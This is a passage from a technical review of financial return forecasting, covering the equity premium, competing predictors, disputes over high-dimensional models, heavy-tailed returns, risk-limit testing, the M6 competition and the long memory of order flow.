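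Traders know these dates well in advance and could easily buy the evening before, yet the gain survived. This suggests that it compensates investors for holding shares through uncertain news, though Gafka and colleagues cite other researchers who attribute the high returns on these days to luck.

Even 69 years of data give only an imprecise estimate of the premium. Quarterly returns had a standard deviation of about 8.5%, so the standard error of their average is about half a percentage point, and the true premium could plausibly lie anywhere between 3% and 11% a year. If returns follow a bell curve and the premium is 1.8% a quarter, the calculated chance that shares beat the interest rate is 58% over a quarter, 66% over a year and 91% over a decade. Allowing for uncertainty about the premium lowers the decade figure to about 89%. The US record may also overstate the premium, since the country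 did unusually well over this period, and part of the premium may compensate investors for the risk of disasters too rare to appear in the sample.

### Predicting how the premium changes

If investors become more afraid of the bad state, the premium rises and the price falls at once. Suppose the contract prices in the example move to 0.3 and 0.7. The share's payoffs have not changed, but its price drops from 90 to 80, so its expected return rises to 25%. A low price relative to dividends or earnings should therefore predict high returns, and researchers have proposed dozens of such predictors.

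Goyal and Welch tested the best-known predictors of the equity premium out of sample in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008). These included dividend yields, earnings-price ratios, interest rates and measures based on consumption. Most had predicted well within the sample used to estimate them, but none would have helped an investor forecast the premium better than its historical average did.

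Campbell and Thompson replied in the same year that many of these regressions do beat the historical average if the forecaster imposes two weak restrictions. The forecaster ignores any estimate whose sign contradicts theory, such as one implying that a high dividend yield lowers expected returns, and replaces any negative forecast of the premium with zero. Both rules remove forecasts that probably come from noise.

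A forecast with a tiny R-squared can be valuable. Suppose the monthly premium averages 0.5% and volatility is 5%. The ratio of the two is 0.1, and its square is 0.01. An investor who adjusts holdings to a forecast with an R-squared of 0.5% raises that square to about 0.015, and the average gain rises in proportion, by about half. Some of the increase comes from taking larger positions, but the ratio of return to volatility still rises by about 22%. The calculation assumes that the investor knows the forecasting rule from the start and has no trading costs.

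Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with 29 newer variables and data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer statistically significant even in-sample, although the sample included the years on which the original findings were based. Half of the rest predicted poorly out of sample. A few still did reasonably well on both tests.

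*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, an earlier version by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov with data to 2020, lists 54 out-of-sample scores, of which 38 are negative. Some variables are counted more than once.

| Predictor | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.14% | −0.12% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.26% | 0.14% |
| Short interest (shares that traders have borrowed and sold) | 0.41% | 0.74% |
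| Factor drawn from many companies' book-to-market ratios | 3.79% | −2.21% |
| Investment relative to capital, quarterly data | 3.90% | 2.26% |
| Company accruals, annual data | 12.82% | 16.68% |

The quarterly and annual scores are not comparable with the others because monthly noise partly cancels over longer periods. The annual tests also use far fewer observations. With so many variables on the list, luck alone should produce a few good scores.

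*What Is the Expected Return on the Market?* (Martin, 2017) uses option prices to put a lower bound on the equity premium. These prices imply a variance for the market's return, with each outcome weighted by what traders pay today for a dollar in that outcome. Martin proved that the premium is at least this variance divided by the gross risk-free return, R_f, if investors are sufficiently averse to risk. The bound averaged about 5% a year and rose above 20% during the 2008 crisis. If it is close to the true premium, expected returns change far more than dividend yields suggest.

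The option prices are observed, but inferring a premium from them depends on the assumption about investors. That assumption fails in the two-state example. The share's return is either 67% or −44%, and with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 its variance is about 0.30. Under the assumption, the premium would be at least 30%, but it is actually 11%.

In Welch and colleagues' tests, Martin's measure had an R-squared of 5.66% in sample and −2.90% out of sample. The tests may somewhat understate how well it forecasts, because they estimated its relation to returns from past data, and the record of suitable option prices is short. A forecaster can instead use the bound as it stands.

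### The dispute over very large models

These tests all used simple regressions, and a more flexible method might find patterns that they miss. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, mixed 15 standard predictors in random proportions and passed each mixture through sine and cosine functions. They used up to 12,000 of the resulting variables to forecast the US market's monthly return, with training windows as short as 12 months.

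Ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are more variables than observations. Ridge regression produces one by penalising large coefficients, and a heavier penalty shrinks all the forecasts towards zero. Kelly and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions and with the right penalty, adding variables keeps improving expected performance.

The table shows their results for 1930–2020. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the interest rate, divided by its volatility. The strategy here is to hold more of the market when the forecast is higher.

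| Training window | Model | Out-of-sample R² | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 predictors, no penalty | −9,764% | −0.11 |
| 12 months | 15 predictors, heavy penalty | −3.8% | 0.46 |
| 12 months | Thousands of variables, heavy penalty | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 120 months | 15 predictors, no penalty | −26.6% | 0.20 |
| 120 months | 15 predictors, heavy penalty | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 120 months | Thousands of variables, heavy penalty | 0.3% | 0.41 |

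Forecasts with a negative R-squared can still make money if they have the right sign but are too large. A forecaster who always predicts three times the true expected return makes larger squared errors than one who always predicts zero. An investor who follows the first forecaster will still hold more of the market when expected returns are higher, and can correct for the scale by taking positions a third as large.

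Most of the improvement in the table comes from the penalty. With the penalty, 15 predictors gave about the same Sharpe ratio as thousands of variables in the short window and a higher ratio in the long window. But the large model had smaller worst losses, and its returns did not merely duplicate the simpler model's. It also cut its market position before 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample, which Kelly and colleagues took as a sign that it had learned something about the economy.

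Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, offers a simpler explanation. When this kind of regression has more variables than months of data and no penalty, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window. Each month's weight depends on how closely its predictors resemble today's. Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so in a 12-month window the most similar month is usually the latest one. The forecast therefore gives most weight to recent returns, as a trend-follower would. It gives less weight to all the returns in the window when the predictors have been volatile.

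To test this, Nagel replaced the 12,000 variables with one line of arithmetic:

f = (0.05/s²) × (12r_t + 11r_{t−1} + … + 1r_{t−11})/78

Here s² is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the past year. Both strategies earned more than their market exposure explains (t = 3.7 for the simple rule and 2.4 for the large model). After Nagel controlled for the simple rule, the large model's extra return fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero (t = 0.9).

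Nagel also added an artificial pattern to the returns, so that gains tended to follow losses and vice versa. A model that learns from its training data should have bet on reversals, but this one kept following trends and did worse than the market. In another test, Nagel scrambled the predictors to remove most of their information while keeping their slow movement, and the model earned nearly the same returns.

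In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud replied that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, the number of its variables, from its effective complexity after shrinkage, and discuss how large models learn from small samples. Kelly works for AQR, an investment firm that may use such methods. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) broadly accepts the reply. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that a short sample hides some real predictability and derives a lower bound on the true amount.

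Fallahgoul (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, derived minimum sample sizes for reliable learning. According to Nagel, these minimums rule out learning complex relationships from windows as short as those in the original study.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, then found that the historical average forecast returns better than the large models. They trace the models' earlier success to the lack of a constant term in the original regressions. The random variables did not average zero, so together they could act as a constant. The resulting forecasts resembled the average return over the training window. When Guo and colleagues subtracted the variables' means, the forecasting power disappeared. This explanation is close to Nagel's, because a 12-month average of past returns is a simple trend-following signal.

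They also proved that if the predictors contain no information, the best penalty is infinite, and the model of thousands of variables becomes the historical average. In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) studies predictors that contain some information, but only a weak signal. A heavy enough penalty lets the large model beat a forecast of zero, except in a special case where it can never win. The weaker the signal, the heavier the penalty has to be. If the link between predictors and returns changes after training, the model needs a stronger signal to win.

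However, zero is a much easier benchmark to beat than the historical average. With a monthly premium of 0.5% and a volatility of 5%, predicting 0.5% every month already gives an R² of about 1% against a forecast of zero.

The critics currently have the stronger case about the US market as a whole. Their simple substitutes reproduce most of the large models' success, and Nagel and Guo et al. both find that this success came mainly before the mid-1970s. This does not settle whether the large models can rank individual shares, where there are far more data to learn from.

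### The premium for insurance against volatility

Investors also pay for protection against volatility, which tends to jump when share prices fall. An asset that gains from high volatility therefore resembles the third asset in the two-state example, which cost 110 and returned −9.1% on average. The variance risk premium is the difference between the variance implied by option prices and the variance investors expect.

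The VIX measures the implied volatility of the S&P 500 over the next month as an annual percentage. Researchers often estimate the premium by squaring the VIX and subtracting the realised variance of the past month. If the VIX is 20 and realised volatility was 16%, the difference is 400 − 256 = 144 in annual terms, or 12 a month. The squared VIX is an observed price, but the past month's variance is only a proxy for the variance that investors expect.

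*Expected and Realized Returns on Volatility* (Hu and Jacobs, 2026) measures the cost of this insurance using 219 VIX futures contracts that expired between 2004 and 2022. VIX futures pay according to the level of the index on a set date. An investor who bought each contract a month before expiry and held it to expiry lost an average of 3.7% a month. Losses were frequent, and the rare gains were very large, including 120% in September 2008 and 354% in March 2020. Over the same period, the correlation between these returns and those of the S&P 500 was between −0.76 and −0.85, depending on the horizon. Sellers earned the 3.7% on average, but took their largest losses when their other investments were also falling sharply.

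These are measured returns. To forecast how the premium changes, Hu and Jacobs need a model of the VIX, and their main one assumes that it drifts back towards a long-run average. Suppose the average is 20, the VIX is at 30, and the gap shrinks by a fifth in a month. The forecast for the VIX is then 28. If the futures price is 29, the expected return is 28/29 − 1, or −3.4%.

More negative forecasts were followed by more negative returns, and the forecasts became more negative after volatility rose. The same measure predicted the S&P 500 in the expected direction, but with less statistical significance. For two-month futures, the forecast explained 39.9% of the variation in returns over the following three years. Some caution is warranted because the 18-year sample contains only six separate three-year periods and the researchers fitted the regression to all of it.

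The variance risk premium has a mixed record as a predictor of the stock market. Hu and Jacobs confirm an earlier finding that a high premium precedes high share returns, most clearly about three months ahead. But in monthly tests by Welch and colleagues, its out-of-sample R-squared was −8.88%, one of the worst on their list.

### Which return patterns competition erases

A pattern that comes from investors' mistakes should fade once other traders learn of it. McLean and Pontiff tested this in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), using 97 published variables that predict which shares will do better than others. Portfolios based on them earned 26% less after the original researchers' sample ended, and 58% less after publication.

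McLean and Pontiff measured both declines but had to infer their causes. The first occurred before most traders could have read about the pattern, so they treated it as an upper limit on the effect of statistical luck in the original studies. They attributed the other 32 percentage points to traders acting on the research. Returns fell less in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where mispricing is harder to correct.

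The Straits Times' *Wall Street's AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* reports a study by Meng and Chen on whether artificial intelligence speeds up this decay. They examined nearly a million institutional fund holdings and found that portfolios had grown more alike as investment firms adopted AI, especially at the firms that used it most. This does not prove that AI caused the similarity. Funds were crowding into technology shares well before the recent adoption of AI.

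They estimate from a model that a profitable signal loses half of its excess return in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI became widespread. After three years, a signal would keep a quarter of its original excess return under the new half-life and between 66% and 74% under the old one. Nobody has yet observed a representative set of signals decaying at the faster rate.

Premiums for bearing risk should last longer, and the volatility premium has so far. Average daily trading volume in VIX futures grew more than 250-fold between 2004 and 2018, so the premium was well known. Yet buyers lost an average of 3.5% a month up to 2015 in an earlier study by Cheng, and 3.7% a month in Hu and Jacobs' sample up to 2022. New sellers can share the risk, but they cannot stop volatility from rising when share prices collapse.

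It is often hard to tell whether a predictor forecasts pay for bearing risk or noise in prices. Gafka and colleagues reasoned that a predictor of pay for economic risk should forecast returns on days when economic news arrives. Only a few predictors did, including past stock market variance and the gap between the yields of risky and safe bonds. Most, among them the price-dividend ratio and the Treasury bill rate, predicted returns only on other days, when prices moved more than later dividends could justify. The researchers concluded that these variables mostly forecast noise in prices. If so, competition can erode these patterns more easily than it can erode the average premium on shares, which might help explain why so many of the variables failed on new data.

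### From a premium to a forecast of direction

The first section noted that a positive expected return tilts the odds towards a rise, more so when volatility is low. If returns follow the bell curve, the chance of a rise is

P(r > 0) = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With an expected return of 0.6% a month, the chance is 58% when volatility is 3% and 54% when it is 6%. If the expected return were zero, it would be 50% at any volatility.

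Christoffersen and Diebold (2006), in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, showed that direction is therefore forecastable even if the expected return never changes. They expected the effect to be clearest at intermediate horizons. Over one day, the same two cases give chances of only 51.7% and 50.9%. Over a year, today's volatility forecast is little help, because volatility will probably return to normal long before the year ends.

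The usual tests of whether rises follow rises are also likely to miss the effect. Portnaya's count of daily directions in the first section looked like chance from one day to the next, which is consistent with the effect.

Knowing the volatility helps very little in forecasting direction. A rise is more likely than a fall in both calm and volatile months, so a forecaster who knows the volatility makes the same calls as one who always predicts a rise. Only the stated probability improves. If calm and volatile months are equally common and the forecaster can tell them apart perfectly, the squared error of the probability forecast is about 0.16% lower than if the forecaster said 56% every month. This gain disappears if the premium rises in proportion to volatility, because μ/σ then stays the same.

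Traders also have no reason to compete the forecast away, because the buyer in the example expects to earn 0.6% in either kind of month. Gains are more frequent in the calm months, but they are also smaller. An earlier version of the paper, *Financial Asset Returns, Market Timing, and Volatility Dynamics*, points out that predictable signs do not imply an inefficient market.

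## Forecasting the distribution of returns

A volatility forecast gives the typical size of the next return, but a bank also needs to know the chance of a loss five or ten times that size. That chance depends on the whole distribution of returns, and forecasters know its general shape fairly well. Very large moves are rare, but far more common than a normal distribution (the bell curve) implies.

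### How quickly large moves become rare

Statisticians call the outer parts of a distribution its tails. The usual description of the tails of returns is a power law:

P(|r| > x) ≈ C/x^α

Here C sets the overall frequency of large moves, and the tail exponent α determines how quickly they become rarer as their size x grows. With an exponent of 3, a move twice as large is 2³ = 8 times rarer, whatever the starting size. Under a normal distribution, each doubling in size reduces the probability by a larger factor, and a move of six standard deviations is about 1.4 million times rarer than one of three.

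The table compares the two. For illustration, the power law starts from a three-standard-deviation move on one day in 100.

| Move larger than | Normal distribution | Power law with exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1 day in 370 | 1 day in 100 |
| 6 standard deviations | 1 day in 507 million | 1 day in 800 |
| 12 standard deviations | 1 day in 3 × 10³² | 1 day in 6,400 |
| 20 standard deviations | 1 day in 2 × 10⁸⁸ | 1 day in 30,000 |

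If volatility is 1% a day, the crash of October 1987 was a move of about 20 standard deviations. The power law in the table predicts a move of that size about once in 118 years, while the normal distribution effectively rules it out.

*Scaling of the distribution of fluctuations of financial market indices* (Gopikrishnan, Plerou and colleagues, 1999) measured the exponent for one-minute returns on the S&P 500 from 1984 to 1996. For moves between 3 and 50 standard deviations, it was 3.05 for rises and 2.94 for falls. For daily returns, it was 3.05 for Japan's Nikkei index and 3.03 for Hong Kong's Hang Seng. A companion paper, *Scaling of the distribution of price fluctuations of individual companies* (Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues, 1999), found 3.10 for rises and 2.84 for falls in the five-minute returns of 1,000 US companies, and 2.96 and 2.70 in the daily returns of about 16,000 companies.

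These exponents contradict Mandelbrot's model of cotton prices, in which the variance is infinite, because a power law with an exponent above 2 has a finite variance. When Gopikrishnan and colleagues fitted only moves between 0.5 and 3 standard deviations, they got exponents of 1.6 and 1.7, which would imply an infinite variance. The exponent of 3 appears only in larger moves, and they had about 1.2 million one-minute returns in which to look for it, while Mandelbrot had roughly 2,000 observations.

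Later estimates mostly agree. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) reports that the tail exponent has consistently been around 3 in other markets and at other sampling frequencies. *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) finds tail exponents close to 3 in the one-minute returns of three cryptocurrencies on four exchanges. Stauffer and Solomon (2008), in *Applications of Physics and Mathematics to Social Science*, suggest that comparing exponents across markets may reveal more about what drives prices than explaining a single crash would.

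One exception comes from *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (Boor, da Silva and colleagues, 2026), which found an average exponent of about 2.1 for returns on US shares between one day's close and the next day's opening. (The paper reports 3.1, but that is the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher than that of the cumulative distribution.) News accumulates while the market is closed, and the price then adjusts in one jump.

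### Where heavy tails come from

Large moves are more common than a normal distribution with constant volatility would predict, partly because volatility changes. Suppose volatility is 2% on one day in ten and about 0.82% on the others, which makes it 1% overall, and that returns on each kind of day follow a normal distribution. A 6% move is three standard deviations on a high-volatility day, so one happens about every 3,700 trading days, or 15 years. If volatility were 1% every day, the average wait would be about two million years.

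Volatility clustering also keeps the tails heavy over longer periods. If returns were independent, weekly returns would be much closer to normal than one-minute returns, because each is the sum of many one-minute returns. Gopikrishnan and colleagues shuffled the one-minute returns, which kept every value but destroyed the clustering, and sums of the shuffled returns soon approached the normal shape. In their original order, returns kept a tail exponent near 3 over periods of up to about four days, and returns on individual shares kept it for up to about 16 days.

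The S&P 500 index seems to keep its heavy tails because its shares make large moves at the same time. Averaging hundreds of shares should otherwise bring an index's returns closer to a normal distribution than a single share's. When Plerou and colleagues shuffled the order of each of the 500 companies' returns separately and rebuilt the index from them, its returns quickly approached a normal distribution.

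### How well the data fix the exponent

To estimate the exponent, a forecaster chooses a threshold x_min and takes the N moves x₁, …, x_N that exceed it:

α = N / [ln(x₁/x_min) + … + ln(x_N/x_min)]

Suppose the threshold is 3% and five daily moves exceed it: 3.3%, 3.6%, 4.2%, 5.1% and 7.5%. Dividing each move by the threshold and adding the logarithms of the results gives 2.06, so the estimated tail exponent is 5/2.06, or about 2.4. If the largest move had been 15%, the estimate would be 1.8. The variance is finite only if the exponent is above 2, so a single day's move can change whether the variance appears to be finite.

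Estimates of the tail exponent α become more precise only slowly as the sample grows. If the moves are independent, the standard error is about α/√N, where N is the number of extreme moves used. Ten years of daily data contain about 2,500 returns, and the largest 1% of them are only 25 moves. With a true exponent of 3, the standard error is 0.6, so estimates from 1.8 to 4.2 would be unsurprising. Real extremes cluster, which makes the estimates even less precise. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a review, cites published exponents between 2 and 5 and a test that found no significant difference between the tails for rises and falls. *A bright future for financial agent-based models* (Lussange, Belianin and colleagues, 2018) gives a range of 2 to 4 and notes that the question is still under discussion.

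This uncertainty matters most for the rarest events. In the table above, a 20-standard-deviation move would occur every 18 years with an exponent of 2 and every 780 years with an exponent of 4.

The estimated tail exponent also depends on the threshold for counting a move as extreme. *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) finds that the estimate for daily S&P 500 returns rises from about 2.5 to about 3 as the sample narrows to the most extreme moves. The true exponent may also change over the years, and such a change would take a long time to detect in daily data from one market. If the exponent rose from 3 in one decade to 4 in the next, the difference estimated from 25 extreme moves per decade would have a standard error of 1, as large as the change itself. Pooling many shares helps, but less than their number suggests, because their extreme moves tend to fall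 on the same days.

A more basic objection is that the tails may not follow a power law. The estimation formula returns an exponent for any set of numbers, even draws from a normal distribution. *Scaling and shape of financial returns distributions* (2025) finds power-law tails in the S&P 500 and its member companies, but not in another set of returns, where volatility follows a curve that eventually falls faster than any power law.

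Boor and colleagues compared a power law with a q-Gaussian as models of returns on 21 US shares, 15 Brazilian shares and several cryptocurrencies. They fitted the power law only to the largest moves, whereas the q-Gaussian, which statisticians call Student's t, is a single curve for the whole distribution. For shares, the power law described extreme returns clearly better over intervals of one to five minutes. From about 15 to 25 minutes, they could no longer distinguish the two models with a likelihood test.

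This objection is weaker than it seems, because the tail of the q-Gaussian is a power law. The two fits differ mainly over longer periods. The fitted power law gives similar exponents at every horizon, whereas the exponents implied by the q-Gaussian rise from about 3 for one-minute returns to about 4 for US shares and 10 for Brazilian shares for five-day returns. The q-Gaussian exponents depend mostly on ordinary returns, and the power-law exponents on a handful of extreme ones, so neither is a reliable guide to five-day crashes. There is strong evidence for heavy tails over short periods, but the exact exponent over a week or a month is not well established.

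### Forecasting and testing a whole distribution

A forecaster can combine a volatility forecast with an assumed shape for the shocks to get a distribution of returns, then read off its quantiles. The 1% quantile is the value the return should fall below on 1% of days. The table gives quantiles for a volatility of 1% and a mean of zero.

| Quantile | Normal distribution | Student's t with exponent 3 |
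|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.64% | −1.36% |
| 1% | −2.33% | −2.62% |
| 0.1% | −3.09% | −5.90% |

The heavy-tailed forecast predicts a smaller loss at the 5% quantile because it puts more probability both near zero and in the extremes. At the 1% quantile, the two forecasts' losses are still fairly close. The choice of tail makes a large difference only for events so rare that there is little data to test that choice.

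A quantile forecast needs its own scoring rule. If q is the forecast for probability p, the usual penalty is p × (r − q) when the return r is above q and (1 − p) × (q − r) when it is below. For the 1% quantile, a return one percentage point below the forecast receives 99 times the penalty of a return one point above it. The average penalty is lowest when returns fall below q exactly 1% of the time.

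Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, proposed a way to test the whole distribution at once. Each day the forecaster calculates

u = F(r)

where F is the forecast probability of a return no higher than a given value. Economists call this the probability integral transform. If the forecast is the normal distribution in the table, a return of −1% gives u = 0.16 and a return of +1% gives 0.84. When the one-day forecasts are correct, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and its past values are no help in predicting the next one.

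A histogram of u shows what is wrong with a forecast. It is high at both ends if the forecast distribution is too narrow, because too many returns land in the tails, and high in the middle if the distribution is too wide. Some common tests are poor at detecting errors in the tails. Boor and colleagues point out that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between forecast and actual cumulative frequencies, is most sensitive near the median. They also use the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the extremes.

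### Loss limits and bunched breaches

Banks apply the same idea to a single quantile. A bank might estimate the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days, called its value at risk, and then count the days with larger losses, called breaches. Over 250 trading days, it should expect 2.5 breaches.

One year's count of breaches is a weak test of the limit. A bank with a correct limit has an 8% chance of no breaches in a year and an 11% chance of five or more. If the true chance of a breach is 2% a day, twice the stated rate, the bank will still have four breaches or fewer in 44% of years.

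The timing of the breaches provides further evidence. Suppose that in the market with one turbulent day in ten, the turbulent days come in long runs. A bank that ignored changes in volatility could set its limit at a loss of 2.63% every day and, in the long run, exceed it on the stated 1% of days. But the chance of a breach would be 9.4% on a turbulent day and only 0.06% on a calm one, so about 94% of the breaches would fall in the turbulent runs. A bank that distinguished the two kinds of day would set the limit at 4.65% on turbulent days and 1.90% on calm ones, and its risk of a breach would be 1% on both.

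If the forecast is correct, the chance of a breach on the day after a breach is still 1%. If breaches are independent and three occur in a year, the chance that all three fall within the same five trading days is about 1 in 1,700. A bank that sees this happen should doubt its limit, even though three is close to the expected 2.5. Losses that arrive together also leave the bank no time to raise new capital or sell risky positions in between. The histogram of u would not reveal this fault in the fixed limit, because a forecast with the right long-run distribution produces a flat histogram whatever order the days come in. The test therefore also requires u to be unpredictable from its own past.

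### The M6 competition

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that tested distribution forecasts on live markets for about a year from March 2022. It covered 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. Every four weeks, entrants gave the probability that each asset's return would be in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on up to the highest. They were therefore forecasting the distribution of each asset's rank rather than the distribution of its returns.

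The organisers scored each forecast with the ranked probability score:

RPS = (1/5) × Σ (Q_j − F_j)²

F_j is the forecast probability that the asset finishes in group j or a lower one, Q_j is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the five groups. Lower scores are better. The benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of finishing in each group, and its average score is always 0.16.

Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 (23%) beat the benchmark, and only three beat it in all twelve periods. The best score, 0.1565, was 2.2% better than the benchmark. The median team scored 0.162, so most entrants would have done better by assigning 20% to every outcome. Overconfidence was part of the reason. Even for the 38 teams that beat the benchmark, outcomes given probabilities above about 30% occurred less often than forecast. However, the average of all the teams' original forecasts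 beat the benchmark.

Forecasters could beat the benchmark without any skill at picking winners. De Vilmarest and Werge finished fifth in the forecasting contest by assuming that assets of the same class had the same expected return and forecasting their volatility instead, as they explain in *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting* (2023). Individual shares move more than diversified funds, so they finish more often at both extremes. Between 2015 and 2020, shares were in the best fifth 28.7% of the time, in the worst fifth 23.7% and in the middle fifth 14.4%. For share funds, the figures were 10.9%, 13.1% and 27.8%.

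Suppose a forecaster gives every share probabilities of 27%, 17%, 12%, 17% and 27%, and every fund 13%, 23%, 28%, 23% and 13%. If those probabilities are right, the average score is 0.1574, a 1.6% improvement on the benchmark, achieved without favouring any asset over another. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (Vilar, 2024) describes an entry that scored 0.1573 and came eighth. The entry averaged how often each asset, and each class of asset, had finished in each group before. Vilar calls such forecasts "largely non-actionable" for investment, because an asset that is equally likely to come near the top or the bottom gives no clear reason to buy or sell it.

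The investment results fit this explanation. Entrants also submitted portfolios, and among the 138 teams with original forecasts, the correlation between forecasting and investment performance was only 0.04. De Vilmarest and Werge add that assets differ in risk, so an efficient market does not imply equal probabilities. The success of 38 teams is therefore poor evidence against efficiency. It does suggest that the spread of returns was easier to forecast than their ranking, though one year is a short test.

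One exception was a fund holding VIX futures, which finished in the worst fifth 62.5% of the time between 2015 and 2020. As the previous section explained, buyers of these futures lose money on average because they are paying for insurance, so even this forecastable ranking came from a risk premium.

### How often, but not when

A tail exponent helps estimate how often extreme moves occur, but not when. Volatility forecasts give some information about timing. In the two-state market, the chance of a 6% move is about 1 in 370 on a turbulent day and practically zero on a calm one. A forecaster who predicted such a move on every turbulent day would still be wrong about 369 times out of 370. However, the forecaster could say with about 97% confidence that a century of trading would contain between 2 and 12 such moves.

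Competition helps explain why the frequency of crashes is easier to forecast than their dates. If traders believed a forecast of a crash's date, they would sell before that day, and the forecast would be wrong. An estimate that such a crash happens about once a century gives them no day on which to sell, so it can stay correct even after everyone knows it.

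## Regularities in trading and in investors' results

People who watch orders arrive at a stock exchange can often forecast whether the next one will be to buy or to sell. In *The long memory of the efficient market*, Lillo and Farmer (2004) found that such forecasts for London shares were right about 75% of the time when recent orders had leaned heavily toward buying or selling. The next price change is much harder to forecast, even though orders move prices.

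These forecasts concern market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. Market orders trade against limit orders, which wait at a stated price until someone accepts it. The ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, the bid is the highest price anyone offers to pay, and the spread is the gap between them.

### The long memory of order flow

Lillo and Farmer studied about 9 million market orders in 20 London shares from 1999 to 2002. They recorded each buy as +1 and each sell as −1, and measured the autocorrelation of the resulting series. It fell roughly as a power law:

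C(τ) ≈ c/τ^γ

Here τ is the gap between two orders, counted in orders, and γ was typically about 0.6. At that value, the correlation at a gap of 1,000 orders is still about a sixteenth of the correlation at a gap of 10. Order signs, like volatility, have long memory. Strictly, this means that γ is below 1, so the sum of the correlations grows without limit as larger gaps are included. Vodafone shares had about 1,300 market orders a day, and their signs were still positively correlated 10,000 orders apart, or more than a week of trading.

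In *Fluctuations and response in financial markets* (2004), Bouchaud, Gefen and colleagues independently found the same pattern in Paris. The review *Limit Order Books* (2010) lists similar findings from New York and Shenzhen. It also cites Axioglou and Skouras, who argued that the London result was an artefact of traders changing their strategies once a day. Lillo and Farmer's data give some reason to doubt this, since the correlation continued for about ten days with no visible break between days.

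The leading explanation is that institutions split large orders. A pension fund that wants a million shares will rarely find that many on offer near the current price, so it buys them in small pieces over hours or weeks. Researchers call the whole purchase a metaorder and the pieces child orders. In 2005 Lillo, Mike and Farmer showed how splitting could produce a power law. Suppose the chance that a metaorder has at least x pieces is 1/x^α. With α = 1.5, only one metaorder in 1,000 has 100 pieces or more, but these few contribute so many orders that about one piece in 13 has at least 100 more to follow it. In general, the share of pieces with at least τ still to come falls as 1/τ^(α−1). Two orders tend to have the same sign if they belong to the same metaorder, so the model predicts

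γ = α − 1

Orders from other traders come in between and weaken the correlation, but they leave the exponent unchanged.

Testing this prediction requires knowing who placed each order. Sato and Kanazawa (2023), in *Can we infer microscopic financial information from the long memory*, obtained nine years of such data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They classed traders as splitters if their buys and sells did not look like coin tosses. Splitters typically made up a quarter of the traders in a share and sent 80% of the market orders. The number of pieces in their metaorders followed a power law. For Toyota shares in 2020, for example, α was about 1.62. Across the exchange, the memory exponent of the whole order flow agreed well with α − 1.

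The researchers used the splitting model itself to correct their estimates of γ for small samples, which makes the test slightly circular, but they report that the uncorrected estimates were also consistent with the prediction. News that arrives in clusters and traders who copy each other may add to the persistence, but splitting seems to account for most of it, at least in Tokyo.

Order signs can stay predictable even when traders act on the forecast, because a pension fund that needs a million shares still needs them even if others have guessed that it is buying. A predicted price rise disappears once traders buy in anticipation of it.

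### Why forecastable orders leave prices hard to forecast

If every buy order raised the price by the same amount, runs of buy orders would produce long, predictable price rises. Lillo and Farmer calculated what Vodafone's returns would have been if each order's effect had depended only on its size, and these hypothetical returns had long memory. The actual price changes caused by market orders showed no clear correlation beyond about ten orders. In France Télécom shares, Bouchaud, Gefen and colleagues estimated that persistence should have magnified the effect of one trade about 50 times over the next 1,000 trades, but the measured effect only doubled and then declined.

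The adjustment works roughly as follows. Suppose that most recent orders were buys, so traders put the chance of another buy at 75%. If a buy raised the price by 1 cent and a sell lowered it by 1 cent, the expected change would be

0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 cents

Traders who see this buy immediately, and the price rises by half a cent before the next order arrives. If that order is a buy, as expected, it moves the price by only the remaining half cent. If it is a sell, the price loses the half cent it had gained in advance plus the usual 1 cent, a fall of 1.5 cents. The general formula is

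price change = λ(ε − ε̂)

where ε is the sign of the order, ε̂ is its expected value (here 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5), and λ is the effect of an order that nobody could foresee. The price responds to the surprise in the order flow, and surprises average zero by definition. In this example, a surprising sell moves the price three times as far as an expected buy.

People who were already planning to sell help cause this. When they see a run of buyers, they can offer more shares at the ask and wait. The next buy order then uses up a smaller fraction of the shares on offer.

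Lillo and Farmer could observe this part of the adjustment directly, because a market order moves the price only if it takes all the shares waiting at the best price. When the next order's sign was hard to forecast, 56% to 58% of orders took them all. When it was easy to forecast, 48% of orders with the expected sign did, compared with 61% of orders with the unexpected sign. This difference is in the right direction but too small to cancel the expected price change on its own, and Lillo and Farmer did not claim that it was sufficient. With a 75% chance of a buy, and assuming that all the resulting price moves are equally large, it would remove only about a quarter of the expected change.

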